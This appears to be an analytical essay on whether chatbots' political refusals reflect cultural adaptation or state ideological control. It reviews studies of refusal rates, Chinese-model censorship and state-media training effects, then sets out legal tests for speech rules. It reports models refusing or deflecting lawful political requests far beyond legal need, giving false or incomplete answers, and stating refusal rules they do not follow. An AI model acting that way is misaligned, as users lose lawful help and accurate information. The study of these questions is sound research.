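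Labeling the Thai rule either "adaptation" or "control" will get part of it wrong. Evidence that Thais sincerely revere the monarchy makes adaptation more likely, but it doesn't make control less likely, because a state can protect itself by enforcing a feeling that most of its citizens share. A better test would separately estimate how much users want a restriction and how much it protects the rulers regardless of what users want.

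Separate estimates also allow different answers for different uses of the same law. Turkish courts relied on Article 8/A both for the insults of July 2025 and for the later allegations about officials. The order about the insults probably suited many Turkish users as well as Erdoğan. But probably few users wanted Turkey to hide a question about fake diplomas, except those the answer might embarrass.

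## Do restrictive speech laws show up in what models refuse?

Journalists could find court records of Turkey's orders against Grok, but a model's refusal to mock a president isn't publicly recorded. To learn whether speech laws affect models, researchers have to send the same requests about different countries to many models and count the refusals.

Several groups published studies of this question in 2026. Many models refuse more often when a request concerns a country that punishes criticism of its rulers, but it is much harder to tell why.

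### Protest flyers and satirical poems

In March 2026 the Oversight Board put seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two asked for political criticism, as a protest flyer and a limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the user should support a government. The other two asked the model to justify violence against an authority or to write a satirical poem about it.

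The requests concerned ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising authority. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States lack such laws or hardly use them. For each place, the Board asked about a named leader, a public office, a ruling institution and the government as a whole. It repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 of a possible 14,000 answers.

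The Board sent its requests in English from Australia, where it is legal to mock any of these rulers. It also switched off the optional content filters of the cloud services that hosted the models, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves.

Models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and poems about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The Board counted a flyer or poem as a refusal if it praised its target or stayed neutral. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, it estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places. The plausible range is wide, from about 2.8 to 27, partly because each group contains only five places.

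The other requests showed no such gap. Models refused to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups, and refused violent content 94% of the time for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones. So the models were not refusing every kind of request more often when it involved a restrictive place.

When models did give an opinion, they were less likely to recommend supporting a restrictive government, but more likely to say there was no good reason to protest against one. The second result may reflect concern for the user more than respect for the government. Models mentioned risk in their reasoning for 133 of the 232 answers that said there was no good reason to protest in a restrictive place, compared with only 18 of 145 for permissive places.

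#### Large differences between models

Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and poem the Board asked for. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about permissive places and 30% of those about restrictive ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% and 59%. So only some of the models account for the average gap, and companies can evidently build a model without it.

The Board's text conflicts with its table on Taiwan for the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models. According to the text, Gemini 3 Flash never refused to write critical material, but the table shows it refusing a quarter of the requests about Taiwan. The table would match the text if its labels for these six models were in the wrong order. The figures for the Claude, Grok and Llama models don't have this problem.

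The refusals also don't closely follow how harshly a country enforces its laws. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five flyers against each of Xi Jinping, the Thai king and the Cambodian king. Yet it wrote all five against President Erdoğan, despite Turkey's many prosecutions for insulting him, and four of five against the Saudi crown prince. If refusals tracked the severity of enforcement, the model would probably have refused more flyers against Erdoğan than against the Cambodian king.

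Taiwan fits the legal explanation even less well. It protects political speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the restrictive countries. Averaged over all ten models, the refusal rate was about 24% for Taiwan and 11% for the other four permissive places, and mixed-up labels wouldn't change these averages. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 47.5% for Taiwan and 7.5% for the other four. No Taiwanese law explains this difference. China claims the island, so the models may have learned to treat the whole subject as sensitive, but the Board did not test that explanation.

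#### Refusals that cite the law

Some answers did cite the law. When the Board asked Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer against the king of Thailand, it declined to write anything that "violates lèse-majesté laws". DeepSeek-V3 gave possible violations of Saudi law as a reason not to criticise the Saudi government.

The Board warns that a model's account of its own refusal isn't reliable, so these answers are weaker evidence than they seem that section 112 affected responses to a user in Australia. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against Erdoğan, citing a rule that it said "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but then wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III.

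If Claude's general rule did not exist, Gemini's legal rule may not exist either. A model trained on thousands of articles about Thai prosecutions can cite the law when it refuses a request, even if Google never instructed it to obey that law. Gemini's answer shows that the model associates criticism of the king with a crime, but not that this association caused the refusal.

### The same petition in a different city

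The Board compared how models treated different rulers, who differ in much more than the laws that protect them. Liu and colleagues instead kept the request the same and changed only the place.

In their experiment, a user who identified as an ordinary citizen asked for help with lawful and peaceful political activity. A request might concern a minimum wage policy in Guangzhou and Wuhan, in Lyon and Marseille, or in the fictional towns of Riverton and Oakvale. Versions of the same request differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The researchers sent 216 requests in English, covering 18 policy topics, to four Chinese models, four American models and two smaller models that anyone can download.

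| Models | Refused about China | Refused about a foreign democracy | Refused about a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese: Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Small downloadable: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

General caution can't explain the gap for the Chinese models, because a generally cautious model would refuse the French request too. The fictional towns also rule out the idea that these models mainly avoid foreign politics or place names. In one case, Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a lawful petition in Canada, but declined to help with the same petition in China and directed the user to official channels.

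American models also treated China differently, though much less than Chinese models did. Their developers don't need to pass China's filing test to serve customers at home, so at least some of the models' caution about China must have another cause. Possible causes include training data that contains articles about arrested protesters, and developers' wish to keep users out of danger. The same causes may explain part of the difference in Chinese models.

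#### Organising others, even for the government

Half of the requests asked for help with something the user would do alone, such as writing an opinion piece. The other half asked for help to organise other people, for instance for a petition, a strike or a public meeting. Half supported the government's policy and half opposed it. These are the Chinese models' refusal rates, averaged over all three kinds of place:

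| User's position | Acting alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The Chinese models refused to help organise support for the government more often than they refused to help one person criticise it. Organising raised refusals by 27 points on average, while opposing the government raised them by 15. For non-political activities, such as a library book drive, organising raised refusals by only about 8 points, but that comparison is uncertain because it covers four models and few non-political requests.

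The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Molly Roberts found a similar pattern on Chinese social media in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013). Censors left much harsh criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together, including posts that supported the government. Rulers have reason to fear any gathering they didn't arrange, because people who have learned to organise in support of them can later organise against them.

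Cultural adaptation doesn't explain this pattern well. If the models were reflecting users' affection for their government, they should help with a rally in its favour. The pattern better fits a state's worry about independent organisation, though a company could also avoid all rallies because they look risky.

Refusals varied widely between companies, which the average doesn't show. When the user wanted to organise others, refusals rose by 49 points for Doubao and 42 for Qwen, but not at all for DeepSeek. DeepSeek had the largest gap in refusals between China and foreign democracies, at 79 points. American models also refused more when the user wanted to organise others (15.0%, compared with 0.5% otherwise), so this sensitivity isn't unique to China.

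#### Deflection in Chinese

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the Chinese models. The effect of organising hardly changed, but the difference in refusals between China and foreign democracies fell from about 62 points to about 18.

Counting only refusals exaggerates that fall. In Chinese, 23% of the answers were deflections, compared with 2% in English. In a deflection, the model hedged heavily or pointed the user to official channels without clearly declining. Counting deflections as failures to help raises the gap in Chinese to about 32 points. That is still much smaller than the gap in English, so a study in one language can mislead readers about a model's behaviour in another. The Chinese results are preliminary because the researchers had not yet settled all disagreements about how to classify the answers.

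A deflection can be harder to notice than a refusal. Someone who asks for help with a petition and gets polite advice about the local complaints office may think she has received the best answer available.

#### A weak result for the overall comparison

Liu and colleagues tested a careful version of the claim that Chinese models refuse political requests more than American ones do, and did not find good evidence for it.

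The test included 58 harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election or planning a coup, and 58 non-political requests of similar severity. Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and American models refused 64.7%, a gap of 24.1 points. The gap for non-political requests was 5.7 points. The political gap was therefore 18.4 points larger, as one would expect if Chinese models had specifically political restrictions.

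With only eight models, however, chance could easily produce such a difference. The researchers tried all 70 ways of labelling four of the eight models "Chinese" and found a difference at least as large in 17 of them. That gives p = 0.243, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The extra political gap also disappeared without GPT-4o and Gemini, two permissive American models.

A high refusal rate on these requests would not necessarily be a fault, since most people would want a chatbot to refuse to plan a coup. The experiment with the changed cities is better evidence of political restrictions because it used lawful requests and compared each model with itself. Rewording the request also got past many refusals, so they hinder users but do not reliably stop them.

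### Questions about Chinese politics

Requests for help with activism are unusual, and most people who ask a chatbot about politics probably want information. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) tested how models respond to such questions. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked pages of the Chinese-language Wikipedia and events that censors had removed from social media. They put each question to nine models 100 times.

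When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model from 2025 in the study, refused about 36% of the time. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time.

Some models gave false or incomplete answers, which was worse than refusing. One Chinese model described the dissident writer Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Another, asked about internet censorship, said the government manages the internet according to law and did not mention its system for blocking foreign sites. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers missed the essential facts altogether, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China.

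A false answer is harder to notice than a refusal, because the user must already know the truth. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes, since every model got some questions completely wrong.

Pan and Xu tried to rule out explanations other than government rules. If Chinese training text alone were responsible, the models should behave very differently in Chinese and English. All of them refused more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. If Chinese companies simply had weaker technology or other commercial goals, the gap between Chinese and foreign models should also appear on harmless subjects, but it shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions.

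The models' release dates also hint that the laws affect refusals. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models at 10%, was based on a version released before China's AI rules took effect in August 2023. The three later Chinese models all refused much more often. But ChatGLM also came from a university, which may have made it more open regardless of the date, and one early model can't establish a trend.

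Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important cause but say their study does not prove it. They also report some evidence that does not depend on counting refusals. The Chinese internet regulator said in its account of its 2025 campaign against AI misuse that companies including 360 had improved their software's accuracy at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". This ties at least some companies' filters to government pressure, though it doesn't show how much of any model's refusal rate the pressure caused.

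### State media in the training data

A government can also influence what models write without making any rules about AI. If a state controls its country's newspapers, developers who collect text in the country's language will get a lot of the state's version of events.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders to questions asked in Chinese than to the same questions in English. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the research, state-controlled media appears in training data, and exposure to it can make a model portray leaders more favourably.

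The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues report that models are more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. They describe the comparison as correlational. Countries with little media freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much training text is available in their languages.

An American company could therefore have no contact with a foreign government and still build a model that praises it. That country's media laws, which may be decades old, would have caused the slant. Because no AI rule was involved, the slant would not count as ideological control, even if the government welcomed it.

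This also makes the Oversight Board's results harder to interpret. A model's training text about Thailand will include few Thai articles that openly criticise the king and many foreign articles about people going to prison for it. Either pattern could lead the model to avoid the subject. The Board suspects that training data explains some of the weaker differences it found, and that later training explains the more consistent ones.

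Companies' own choices are another cause. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and measured how favourable the descriptions were. Models from different regions differed, but American models, which share one legal system, also differed from one another over progressive values. Chinese models aimed at the domestic market also differed from those aimed abroad. A political difference between two models therefore isn't enough to show that different laws caused it.

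### How caution can look like censorship

Even where the law causes refusals, they may go far beyond what it requires. This problem, called collateral censorship, is an old one for websites and publishers. The American legal scholar Jack Balkin describes it in *Old-School/New-School Speech Regulation* (2014) as what happens when a state makes one private party liable for another's speech. The liable company has little to gain from defending someone else's words and a lot to lose.

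A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a lawful answer earns a company 0.1 yuan and a forbidden one costs it 10,000 yuan in penalties. The company should refuse whenever the chance that officials will object is greater than:

0.1 ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 100,000

At that rate it will refuse almost anything that looks political. If the state also charged the company 100 yuan for each needless refusal, the company could accept a risk of about 1 in 100 before refusing. These figures are invented, but they show why China's filing test limits refusals as well as requiring them. The limit applies only to the kinds of question in the test, which may well not include requests for help with an opposition article.

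Liu and colleagues found behaviour that fits this explanation. The Chinese models refused 42% of requests to criticise a government even when the user wanted no help with organising. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models only to sort such requests by whether they would mobilise other people. Three of the four models completed the task and correctly classified criticism by a lone user 95% of the time. So these models could distinguish criticism from organising, but they often refused both kinds of request.

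In a stranger example from Pan and Xu, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. If that explanation is right, a restriction meant for political subjects also blocked an ordinary travel question, which Chinese officials are very unlikely to have wanted.

Broad refusals may harm the state that caused them. Liu and colleagues point out that a government that tolerates some criticism learns from it about corrupt officials and failed policies. A chatbot that won't help anyone write a complaint removes that source of information. The breadth of a model's refusals is therefore a poor guide to what the state wanted.

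Any penalty that frightens companies enough can lead to collateral censorship, whatever the law's purpose. If Germany's ban on Holocaust denial frightened a company into making its model refuse every question about the camps, a researcher who saw only the refusals might suspect an official doctrine, even though they came from the company's fear of breaking a defensible law.

Liu and colleagues mention that training models to refuse dangerous requests might also make them more likely to refuse harmless ones that resemble them. Their data can't separate this effect from fear of penalties or the effects of training text. Knowing that a model comes from China doesn't show which influence is responsible, because the country's laws, its available text and its companies' habits could all affect the model.

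### The countries nobody compared

Testing whether coercion indicates ideological control requires countries that have one without the other. The Board's sample has no such countries, since Freedom House rates all five of the sample's restrictive countries "not free" and all five of its permissive places "free".

| | Enforces penalties for criticising authority | Rarely or never does |
|---|---|---|
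| Rated free | None in the sample | Chile, Japan, Taiwan, United Kingdom, United States |
| Rated not free | Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey | None in the sample |

The difference between 14% and 34% could therefore come from the speech laws, from how repressive the countries are in other ways, or from what the world's press writes about them. Spain could help separate these explanations, because it is a free country whose courts have convicted people of insulting the crown. So could an unfree country that relies on friendly media owners instead of prosecutions to limit criticism. If models freely criticised the Spanish king but refused to criticise that country's president, repression in general would be a better explanation than speech laws.

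The sample also lacks a free country that enforces a law against Holocaust denial, such as Germany or France. Liu and colleagues did test requests set in France or Germany, in at least three of their 18 topics. The American models refused none of the requests set in foreign democracies, including those for help organising against French pension reform. But none of the topics was about Nazi crimes, where a denial law would be most likely to cause refusals.

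In a useful study, researchers would ask models for lawful things close to the offence of Holocaust denial, such as an explanation of deniers' arguments for a school lesson, a petition to repeal the German ban, or an article comparing the Holocaust with another genocide. Asking for denial itself would not be enough, because a company may forbid it everywhere under its own policy on hatred. Each lawful request would come in two versions, identical except that one is set in Germany and the other in a free country without such a law. The researchers would then make matching requests about subjects protected by law in China and Thailand, including petitions to repeal those laws.

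If models refused more when the request was set in Germany, that would suggest that even a law meant to protect living people can produce the refusals that observers take as a sign of doctrine. If they refused only for China and Thailand, refusals would be a better sign of ideological control, although the difference could still come from news coverage or training text. The study would need many countries of each kind, because with Germany alone, as with the single early Chinese model, nobody could tell whether the law or something else about that case caused the refusals.

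## Which further questions separate control from adaptation?

Counting refusals shows how a model behaves, but not whether there was a state rule behind them or why the state made it. The rule's text, the court decisions on it and the ways to change it are mostly public and are better evidence of its purpose.

Human rights lawyers have long had to distinguish justified limits on speech from abusive ones, so their tests are a good place to start. But these tests are for judging whether a state may restrict some speech, and a rule can fail them without promoting any ideology.

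### The three-part test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty from 1966, protects the right to seek, receive and impart information. Its third paragraph lets a state limit expression if the limit passes a three-part test:

- A clear and public law sets out the limit.
- The limit serves a permitted aim, which can be other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.
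- The limit is necessary for that aim and proportionate to it.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains how to apply the test. The state must justify the limit by identifying the precise threat, showing a direct and immediate connection between the threat and the words, and choosing the least intrusive measure that would work.

Officials could call almost any criticism a threat to public order, so the Committee says a state may never punish publishers or block websites merely for criticising the government or the political system it supports.

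Paragraph 38 applies this to heads of state. The Committee considers them open to criticism like other public figures, expresses concern about lèse-majesté laws, and objects to heavier penalties based solely on who was insulted. Thailand's maximum sentence for insulting the king is 15 years, compared with two for ordinary published defamation. Turkey's is four years for insulting the president and two for insulting anyone else. Germany also introduced a heavier penalty in 2021, when it extended a law on attacks against politicians to cover insults. The maximum is three years, instead of the usual two for a public insult.

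The treaty doesn't bind China, which signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, or the UAE, which never joined. For those two countries, the Committee's reasoning matters only as far as it is convincing.

### The Rabat threshold

Article 20 of the same treaty requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. In October 2012, experts meeting in Rabat, Morocco, agreed on when such incitement should be a crime. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2013), reports that about 45 experts from different cultures and legal traditions took part in that meeting and the workshops before it.

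The Rabat Plan of Action has six factors, and *One-pager on “incitement to hatred”* (2022) explains that a statement must meet all six to be a crime. The last column below covers how each factor would apply to a chatbot's answer.

| Factor | What a court examines | Fit with a chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Social and political conditions at the time | Good |
| Speaker | The speaker's standing with the audience | Poor, since a model holds no position in society |
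| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite hatred | Poor |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative the words are | Good |
| Extent | How public the words are and how many people they reach | Poor for private chats |
| Likelihood | Whether the words would probably lead to action against the group | Fair |

An early version of OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012) recommends that states use criminal punishment only as a last resort and also consider civil and administrative remedies.

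### Why these tests fit AI output badly

Intent is the hardest part of the Rabat test to meet, because negligence and recklessness are not enough for a conviction. To treat one of Grok's posts about Auschwitz as criminal incitement, prosecutors would have to find a person who meant to stir up hatred, and showing only that a company had tested its chatbot badly would not be enough.

The model can't take that person's place. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses an argument by the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn that language models can't make assertions. On their view, a speaker must be open to sanction by others to assert something, and losing credibility isn't bad for a model. People can stop trusting a chatbot without punishing it, just as they can with a broken thermometer.

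A chatbot's audience is also hard to measure. A leaflet gives everyone the same words, while a chatbot may give a million people slightly different answers in private. A court would find an audience of one if it looked at a single conversation, but a larger audience than most newspapers have if it looked at the whole service.

These difficulties mostly don't arise when someone posts the output. That person chose to publish it and has an audience, so a court can examine their intent in the usual way. Brown treats posting output separately from a conversation between a user and a chatbot.

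For private conversations, Brown suggests starting with the user's right to receive information. A law that stops a chatbot from criticising the government affects what its users can learn, even if the chatbot has no rights of its own. He cites the US Supreme Court case *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the government had refused a visa to a Belgian Marxist. The justices recognised that this affected the free speech rights of the Americans who wanted to hear him, though they upheld the refusal. A listener's right also fits the definition of cultural localization, which depends on what users expect.

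Others think the missing human speaker matters less. *The Disintegration of Free Speech (2026)* calls the speaker's nonhuman character "beside the point", because people design chatbots and write the prompts. *The Mutations of Machine Speech (2026)* notes that treating AI output as protected speech could, oddly, give the law's strongest protection to words produced without intent or accountability. It describes the alternative of treating the chatbot as a product under consumer law.

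Turkey has avoided these questions by restricting the output instead of prosecuting a speaker. Yurtsever (2025), in *Regulating AI Speech In Turkey*, concludes from the Grok orders that the authorities treat AI output as publishable content, regardless of how a model generated it. A blocking order doesn't require proof of intent, so the intent requirement, the main safeguard in the Rabat test, protects people from prison but does little to stop a state from removing what a chatbot wrote.

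### Eight questions about a rule

The legal tests still give good reasons to ask about particular features of a rule. The questions below concern facts that outsiders can usually check.

1. **Whom does the rule protect?** A rule that protects a ruler or doctrine serves the people who made it, while a rule that protects people at risk can serve its users. Protecting politicians is not always suspicious. California and Hawaii ban deceptive AI content about candidates around elections, according to Calvet-Bademunt (2026), in *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics*, and such a ban can protect challengers and voters as well as the people in office.

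2. **Can people criticise the rule and campaign to repeal it?** If they can, their failure to do so is some evidence that they accept it. If they can't, their silence is not.

3. **Does an independent court decide?** Officials who rule on criticism of their own government are judges in their own case. The best sign of independence is that the government sometimes loses.

4. **Can people predict what the rule bans?** Vague words let officials choose whom to punish. The Rabat experts described a widespread pattern in which states left real incitement unpunished but used vague laws against minorities.

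5. **Does the rule require statements as well as forbid them?** A user who meets silence can look elsewhere, but a required doctrine reaches everyone who asks. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that freedom of expression includes the freedom not to express an opinion. Compulsory health warnings are different, because they give users facts they can check.

6. **Does a company need approval before release, and of what?** The Committee accepts licences for broadcasters if the criteria are clear and objective, partly because there are only so many frequencies to share out. Chatbots don't use up frequencies, so a state needs another reason to license them. Testing for dangerous capabilities could be one, but testing for loyalty could not.

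7. **Can people use an unlocalized alternative?** The Committee says that restrictions on websites should normally target specific content and not a whole site. An alternative also limits what any one rule can hide.

8. **Does the user learn what was removed, and why?** OpenAI promises this for ChatGPT. The Oversight Board wants all AI companies to identify the country and restriction behind an affected answer, and to disclose informal government pressure too. Meta already tells users when it removes their posts because of a government request, so such notices are practical, at least on social media.

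### Applying the questions

The table covers China's filing regime, the German and French laws on Holocaust denial, Thailand's section 112, Turkey's orders against Grok, the special ChatGPT planned for the UAE, and the American purchasing rules on "woke AI".

| | China | Germany and France | Thailand | Turkey | UAE | US procurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected? | People at risk and the party-state | Mainly people at risk | The monarchy | The president, religion, officials | Reportedly the monarchy | Government buyers, perhaps also the administration's views |
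| Can people seek repeal? | Only of minor parts | Yes | At serious risk | At some risk | At serious risk | Yes |
| Who decides? | Regulators, and courts under the party | Independent courts | Courts that also punish reformers | Judges of doubtful independence | Unknown | Agencies, then courts |
| Is it predictable? | No | Mostly | No | No | Unknown | Partly |
| Does it require statements? | In effect, yes | No | No | No | Reportedly | Accuracy, but no set doctrine |
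| Is approval needed first? | Yes, including for political content | No | No | No | Unknown | Only to sell to agencies |
| Is there an alternative? | Blocked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Must users learn of changes? | No | No | No | No | Only by OpenAI's promise | Yes, of ideological slant they did not ask for |

The table shows large differences between China, Thailand and Turkey, although the Oversight Board grouped them together for its experiment and Suzor calls all three repressive in *An Export We Don't Want*.

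In China, the most important question is whether people can safely call for repeal. Industry could criticize the content rule during the 2023 consultation, but people can't safely oppose the part that protects the party. Anyone who publicly campaigned to let chatbots argue against one-party rule would risk prosecution for subversion.

Thailand resembles Germany in several rows. It doesn't require approval for chatbots or make them praise the king, and Thais can use foreign models. However, section 112 protects rulers, and the Constitutional Court dissolved a party that tried to soften it. Activists now campaigning for lighter penalties can't know whether a court will later treat their campaigning as an offence. These answers should count for more than the others, because section 112 would look fairly mild if all were weighted equally.

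Germany's favourable answers could also change. The Eternally Radical Idea's *FIRE weighs in on Oversight Board AI report* (July 2026) listed an article on a German bill to criminalise denying Israel's right to exist. Whether a state has a right to exist is a matter of opinion, so the argument that denial is a proven falsehood would not apply. Supporters could say the law would protect Jews in Germany, while opponents could say it would protect a foreign state and German foreign policy. Germans could still campaign against the law, which would distinguish it from Thailand's.

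Too many of these questions remain unanswered to reach a verdict on the UAE. Publishing the contract's content rules would resolve much of the uncertainty. If the UAE keeps them secret, researchers who can get access to both the special version and the global one could ask each the same political questions.

### When the answers conflict

Several features of Turkey's August 2026 order blocking two Grok posts about alleged fake diplomas point away from ideological control. A judge issued the order, and it covered only those posts, not the whole chatbot. Turkey didn't require Grok to post a flattering version, companies don't need political approval before launch, and people could use other chatbots. But the order protected a university with ties to the president's allies, and its national security grounds hardly fit posts about diplomas.

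Even the answer about the court is weaker than it looks. In 2017 the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, criticised Turkey's criminal judgeships of peace, partly because appeals against one such judge went to another. Yurtsever also describes a draft law from late 2025 that would speed up the removal of AI content and give administrators more power, including the power to order urgent blocks in sensitive cases.

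These questions measure different things, so counting good and bad answers would wrongly place the August order near the acceptable end. Whom a rule protects and whether people can oppose it concern its purpose, while the availability of alternatives and the number of blocked posts concern its reach. The order looks like ideological control with limited reach, and its small scale doesn't make it an adaptation to Turkish culture.

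California shows the opposite conflict. *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, from the American free speech group FIRE, criticises a law, taking effect mainly in July 2027, on what companion chatbots may say to minors. FIRE asks how a company can tell when a chatbot has used "excessive praise or flattery". The objection is reasonable, and a cautious company might make its chatbot too cold to be useful. But the law protects children from manipulation and Californians can campaign against it, so its vagueness, though a fault, is not much of a reason to suspect an official doctrine.

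### Do the questions assume liberal values?

Governments that defend their own standards have a serious objection to this list. In the 1993 Bangkok Declaration, more than 30 Asian states, including China and Thailand, accepted that human rights are universal but asked others to consider them in light of each country's history, culture and religion. That year, the Singaporean diplomat Bilahari Kausikan argued in *Asia's Different Standard* that the world agrees on fewer rights than many Western governments claim.

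Applied to AI, their case might begin with the claim that every society puts some things beyond ordinary argument. Liberal societies restrict speech mainly when it threatens individuals, and the questions treat that choice as normal. But in a country held together by a monarchy or a revolution, an attack on the founding institution can harm everyone, and so can a noisy campaign to permit such attacks. The case could then add that a few foreign companies build the most capable models, which are trained largely on foreign texts and tested against foreign values, so a state that sets its own rules may be defending its culture against those companies. OpenAI reports that governments have told it they want AI they can help build, not just translations.

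Parts of human rights law support the complaint that the legal tests are not neutral. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that limits based on public morals must not come exclusively from one tradition, which is a hard condition to meet in a country where nearly everyone shares one religion. The Committee also refuses states a "margin of appreciation", the room to judge for themselves what their society needs. The European Court of Human Rights allows one. In *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), it upheld Britain's seizure of a schoolbook containing frank advice on sex, because views of morality differed between European countries.

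The question about repeal relies on far fewer liberal assumptions. A government that calls its rule cultural is claiming that its people want it, and letting them criticize the rule openly would show whether they do. Thais could debate section 112 freely and still decide to keep every word, which would be far better evidence for the cultural defence than anything the government can offer now.

A defender of the rule might answer that debating it would do too much damage. That may be true in a country close to civil war, but it doesn't show that people agree with the rule. Their agreement would remain uncertain unless secret ballots or anonymous surveys could provide the missing evidence. If the defender instead says that the rule is right whatever people think, he is no longer describing cultural localization, and his position is close to the definition of ideological control.

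The questions about courts and prior approval rest on liberal ideas about dividing power. Someone who rejects those ideas can delete both rows from the table with little effect, because China's and Thailand's rules would still protect those in power from people who can't safely oppose them, unlike the German and French laws.

### Which answers are hardest to fake?

Governments can also learn which answers make their laws look legitimate. MIT Free Speech Alliance's *Postcards from the Global Free Speech Recession*, a review of a book by Jacob Mchangama and Jeff Kosseff, gives two examples. Rwandan officials cited German and French denial laws to defend laws that President Paul Kagame has used against opponents. Venezuela's government has used its "Anti-Hate Law" against critics, and a supporter of that law said a German law on social media had inspired it.

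Judged by its text alone, Rwanda's law against genocide denial would seem justified. The 1994 genocide happened, and denial can frighten survivors, who live among the killers. But in 2010 the opposition politician Victoire Ingabire said at the national memorial that Hutu victims of other crimes also deserved recognition. Rwandan courts convicted her of minimising the genocide, among other offences, and the Supreme Court raised her sentence to 15 years. In 2017 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Rwanda had violated her freedom of expression. A government can therefore easily fake a law's stated purpose, just as it can call a licence a "filing" or give a court a reassuring name.

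A government's practice is harder to fake, especially where outsiders can check it. Researchers can ask people inside a country to open a foreign chatbot every week and record whether it works. They can send the same request from two countries, compare the answers, and see whether the user receives a notice. They can also count how often the government loses speech cases that matter to it. Germany's Constitutional Court, for example, has overturned a conviction for playing down Nazi crimes, and France's Constitutional Council has struck down a denial law that parliament had passed.

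Freedom to seek repeal is probably the hardest to fake, because a government that really grants it gives up some control. But a careful ruler can tolerate a few critics while they have no chance of success. In early 2023 a Thai party was openly campaigning to soften section 112, and an observer could have counted that in the law's favour. The Constitutional Court ordered the party to stop only after it had won the most seats. Evidence of this freedom is therefore strongest if the critics looked likely to win at the time.
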